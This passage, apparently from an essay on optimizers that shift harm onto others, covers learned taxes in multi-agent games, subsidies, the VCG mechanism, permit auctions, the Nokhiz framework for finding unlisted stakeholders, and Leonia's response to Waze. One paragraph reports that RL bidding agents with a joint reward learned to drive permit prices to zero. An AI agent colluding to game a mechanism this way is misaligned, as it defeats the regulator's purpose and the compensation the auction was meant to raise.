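One of the test games is an escape room. An agent that gets through the door earns 10 points, but the door opens only if another agent pulls a lever, and that agent loses 1 point. Selfish agents wait for someone else to pull it, and nobody gets out. If the planner takes 30% of the winner's 10 points and gives it to the agent at the lever, one agent ends up with 7 points and the other with 2, so both gain by cooperating. In the experiments, groups of two and three agents reached the best possible total under the learned taxes.

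In the other game, agents pick apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans up the waste nearby, but cleaning earns nothing. With five agents and the learned taxes, one agent became a full-time cleaner, two did some of each job, and two only picked apples. The pickers paid heavy taxes, and the cleaner received most of its income as an allowance.

The planner needs the complete state of the game, every agent's action and the sum of everyone's rewards. A game supplies this information, but a city or an employer would have to measure it. The rewards also have to be on comparable scales. Because the planner counts only their expected total, it could make one agent's outcome more uncertain, as the delivery program did.

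A price can also be a reward for doing less harm. In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, Helou (2026) simulates an agent that moves along a line toward a goal. It can go fast and pollute heavily, go slowly and pollute less, or take a detour that is worse for the agent but cleans up some of the pollution. The pollution builds up and harms a second party, called the principal. Without a subsidy, the agent nearly always learned to go fast. When the principal offered a fixed subsidy for the detour, the agent took the detour more often, especially early on. Average pollution fell, and the two parties' combined welfare rose.

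The designer in this simulation set the subsidy to match the agent's private cost of taking the detour. In the accompanying theory, the principal has to discover that cost. It offers a payment for an action, watches how often the agent takes that action, and raises or lowers the offer, halving the range of possible costs each time. If an agent accepts $8 but refuses $4, for example, the next offer is $6. This works only if the principal can observe what the agent does in each situation and the agent learns well enough to respond sensibly to the offers.

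This approach doesn't require an outsider to measure the harm, because whoever suffers it makes the offers. But they also have to pay, which a supplier may be able to afford. An hourly worker is much less able to pay a shop not to cancel shifts, and many people would think it unfair to ask them to.

### Asking people what the harm is worth

Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, survey ways to make learning agents account for the harm they do to each other. They point out that a Pigouvian tax requires a central authority with a fairly accurate estimate of the harm and the power to collect the tax. They are more interested in mechanisms that let the agents reveal what the harm is worth.

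The best known is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism. Each party reports how much it values every possible decision, and the mechanism picks the one with the highest total value. Each party then pays the amount by which its presence makes the others worse off.

In the slow-season example, cancelling a shift is worth $10 to the shop, and keeping it is worth $100 to the worker. The mechanism keeps the shift, and the worker pays $10, because the shop would have been $10 better off without the worker's report. If the shift were worth only $6 to the worker, the mechanism would cancel it and the shop would pay $6. Neither side gains by exaggerating, because each side's payment depends on the other's report.

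The mechanism makes the right decision both times, but the worker either pays to keep a shift or loses it and gets nothing, because all payments go to whoever runs the mechanism. Ng and colleagues also describe versions in which the payments add up to zero. Every version measures values in money, though, so a harm counts for less if the person who suffers it can't pay much to avoid it.

Honesty is also harder to guarantee over many steps. Ng and colleagues prove that honesty is the best policy for agents that fully understand their environment, provided the other agents are honest too. They note that this is harder to achieve when agents are still learning what they value.

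A regulator can also use permits, which fix the total amount of harm and let the parties trade the right to cause it, so that the market sets the price. In an example by Ng and colleagues, two oil refineries emit about 303,000 tons of greenhouse gases a day if pollution is free, and less than 29,000 tons if they pay $190 per ton. The regulator instead caps emissions at 15,000 tons and auctions that many permits. With simple bidding, the refineries pay an average of about $750 per permit.

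The researchers then had two reinforcement learning programs bid. When each program's reward was its own refinery's profit, the average price settled at $100. When the reward was their joint profit, they learned to drive the price to zero, although their only way to communicate was seeing how many permits each had won. The cap still limited pollution, but the price no longer reflected the harm, and the auction raised no money to compensate anyone. A limit on the harm itself is harder to get around than a price that depends on the bids.

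### Finding the people nobody listed

Limits, taxes and permits all require someone to identify who or what is being harmed. Nokhiz and colleagues propose a six-step framework for cases in which the original list of those harmed was incomplete. The steps are to start with the existing objective, identify everyone it affects, work out why it left some of them out, choose a way to measure the effect on those people, look for knock-on effects, and decide which part of the organization should deal with the problem.

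They distinguish three reasons for leaving people out, and give an example of each:

- **Ignorance.** In the water cooler example from earlier, the company didn't realize that people valued their conversations. Nokhiz and colleagues add the costs and benefits of these conversations to the objective.
- **Error.** A company trains a hiring program on past decisions, wrongly assuming that they were unbiased. Here they add a constraint based on a US guideline, so that every group's hiring rate is at least 80% of the highest group's.
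- **Short-term priorities.** A company uses aggressive discounts to raise this quarter's sales, although customers may then buy less at full price. They add a term for the long-term welfare of the company and its customers, minus the harm to others.

The distinction is useful because each cause needs a different response. Better information can correct ignorance, but it won't change the behavior of a manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's sales. Nokhiz and colleagues suggest monitoring as the best way to address ignorance, rules and compliance for error, and long-term planning for short-term priorities.

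But a company can also leave people out because including them would cost it money, now and later. A shop that sends staff home when it rains knows that they lose pay, and if they have nowhere better to work, the shop may never lose money by doing this. None of the three categories fits this case well, although it is the central one for variance transfers.

The water cooler example has a similar gap. Nokhiz and colleagues count conversations as a benefit if they help the company, for example by producing ideas. The corrected objective still omits an employee's enjoyment of a chat that produces nothing, except to the extent that it keeps the employee from quitting.

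Any list of the people affected may also leave some out. For the discount campaign, Nokhiz and colleagues list customers and competitors as affected outsiders. They don't mention suppliers, although promotions are one of the main causes of the bullwhip effect. They acknowledge that their framework isn't a complete method for finding everyone affected.

Whenever a forecast is wrong, something has to absorb the difference. An auditor can therefore find the people who bear uncertainty more directly, by picking a few days when demand was far from the forecast and tracing what happened next. Anyone who waited, held extra stock, stayed available or changed their plans belongs on the list of affected people, even if nobody considered them when writing the objective.

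### Acting from outside the system

Even a complete list is of little use if the operator has no reason to act on it. *POTs* proposes "protective optimization technologies", tools that affected people can use without the operator's cooperation. The tools change the information or conditions that the optimizer responds to, not its objective. Designers look for the changes that need the fewest resources to make the optimizer's best choice less harmful to the people affected.

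The main example is Waze, a navigation app that looks for each driver's fastest route. Leonia, New Jersey, lies next to a busy highway near a bridge into New York City. When the highway was slow, Waze sent drivers through the town, crowding its streets. The town tried closing its streets to outsiders, but this turned out to be illegal.

*POTs* calculates how the town could instead make the shortcut too slow to be worth taking. The researchers represented Leonia as a map of 251 junctions and 661 stretches of road, and assumed that Waze sends cars through the town whenever that is faster than taking the highway. The town can slow any stretch with measures such as lower speed limits, stop signs or speed bumps. A program then finds the shortest total length of road the town must slow so that every route through town takes longer than the highway.

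Without changes, the shortcut becomes attractive when average highway speed falls below about 31 mph. If the town can add 25% to the driving time on a stretch of road, it can keep the cars away until highway traffic slows to 26 mph. If it can add 75%, the threshold falls to 19 mph. For Lieusaint, a larger town in France, adding 75% lowers the threshold from 16 mph to about 10 mph. In very heavy traffic, drivers would still take the shortcut. These figures are calculated from map data, and no town has tested the study's plans on real traffic.

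People need some control over an optimizer's inputs to use a tool like this. A town controls its roads, and Uber drivers have some control if they act together. *POTs* describes how groups of drivers have switched off the app at the same time to create a shortage that raises fares. One shop worker has much less control. Reporting fewer available hours could prevent some short-notice shifts, but the scheduling program would probably give the hours to someone else.

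These tools can also move the harm to other people, and *POTs* says this is sometimes the aim, if the harm will do less damage elsewhere. When Uber drivers raise fares, riders pay more. Leonia's residents would also have to drive on the slower streets, and the drivers who used to cut through would be stuck on the highway or look for another shortcut.

The town's plan also has an objective, which is to keep the app from sending cars through Leonia with as few changes to its roads as possible. That objective leaves out the drivers on the highway and the residents of the next town. If that town also slows its streets, the drivers lose their second shortcut, and residents of both towns have slower trips every day, even when the highway is clear.
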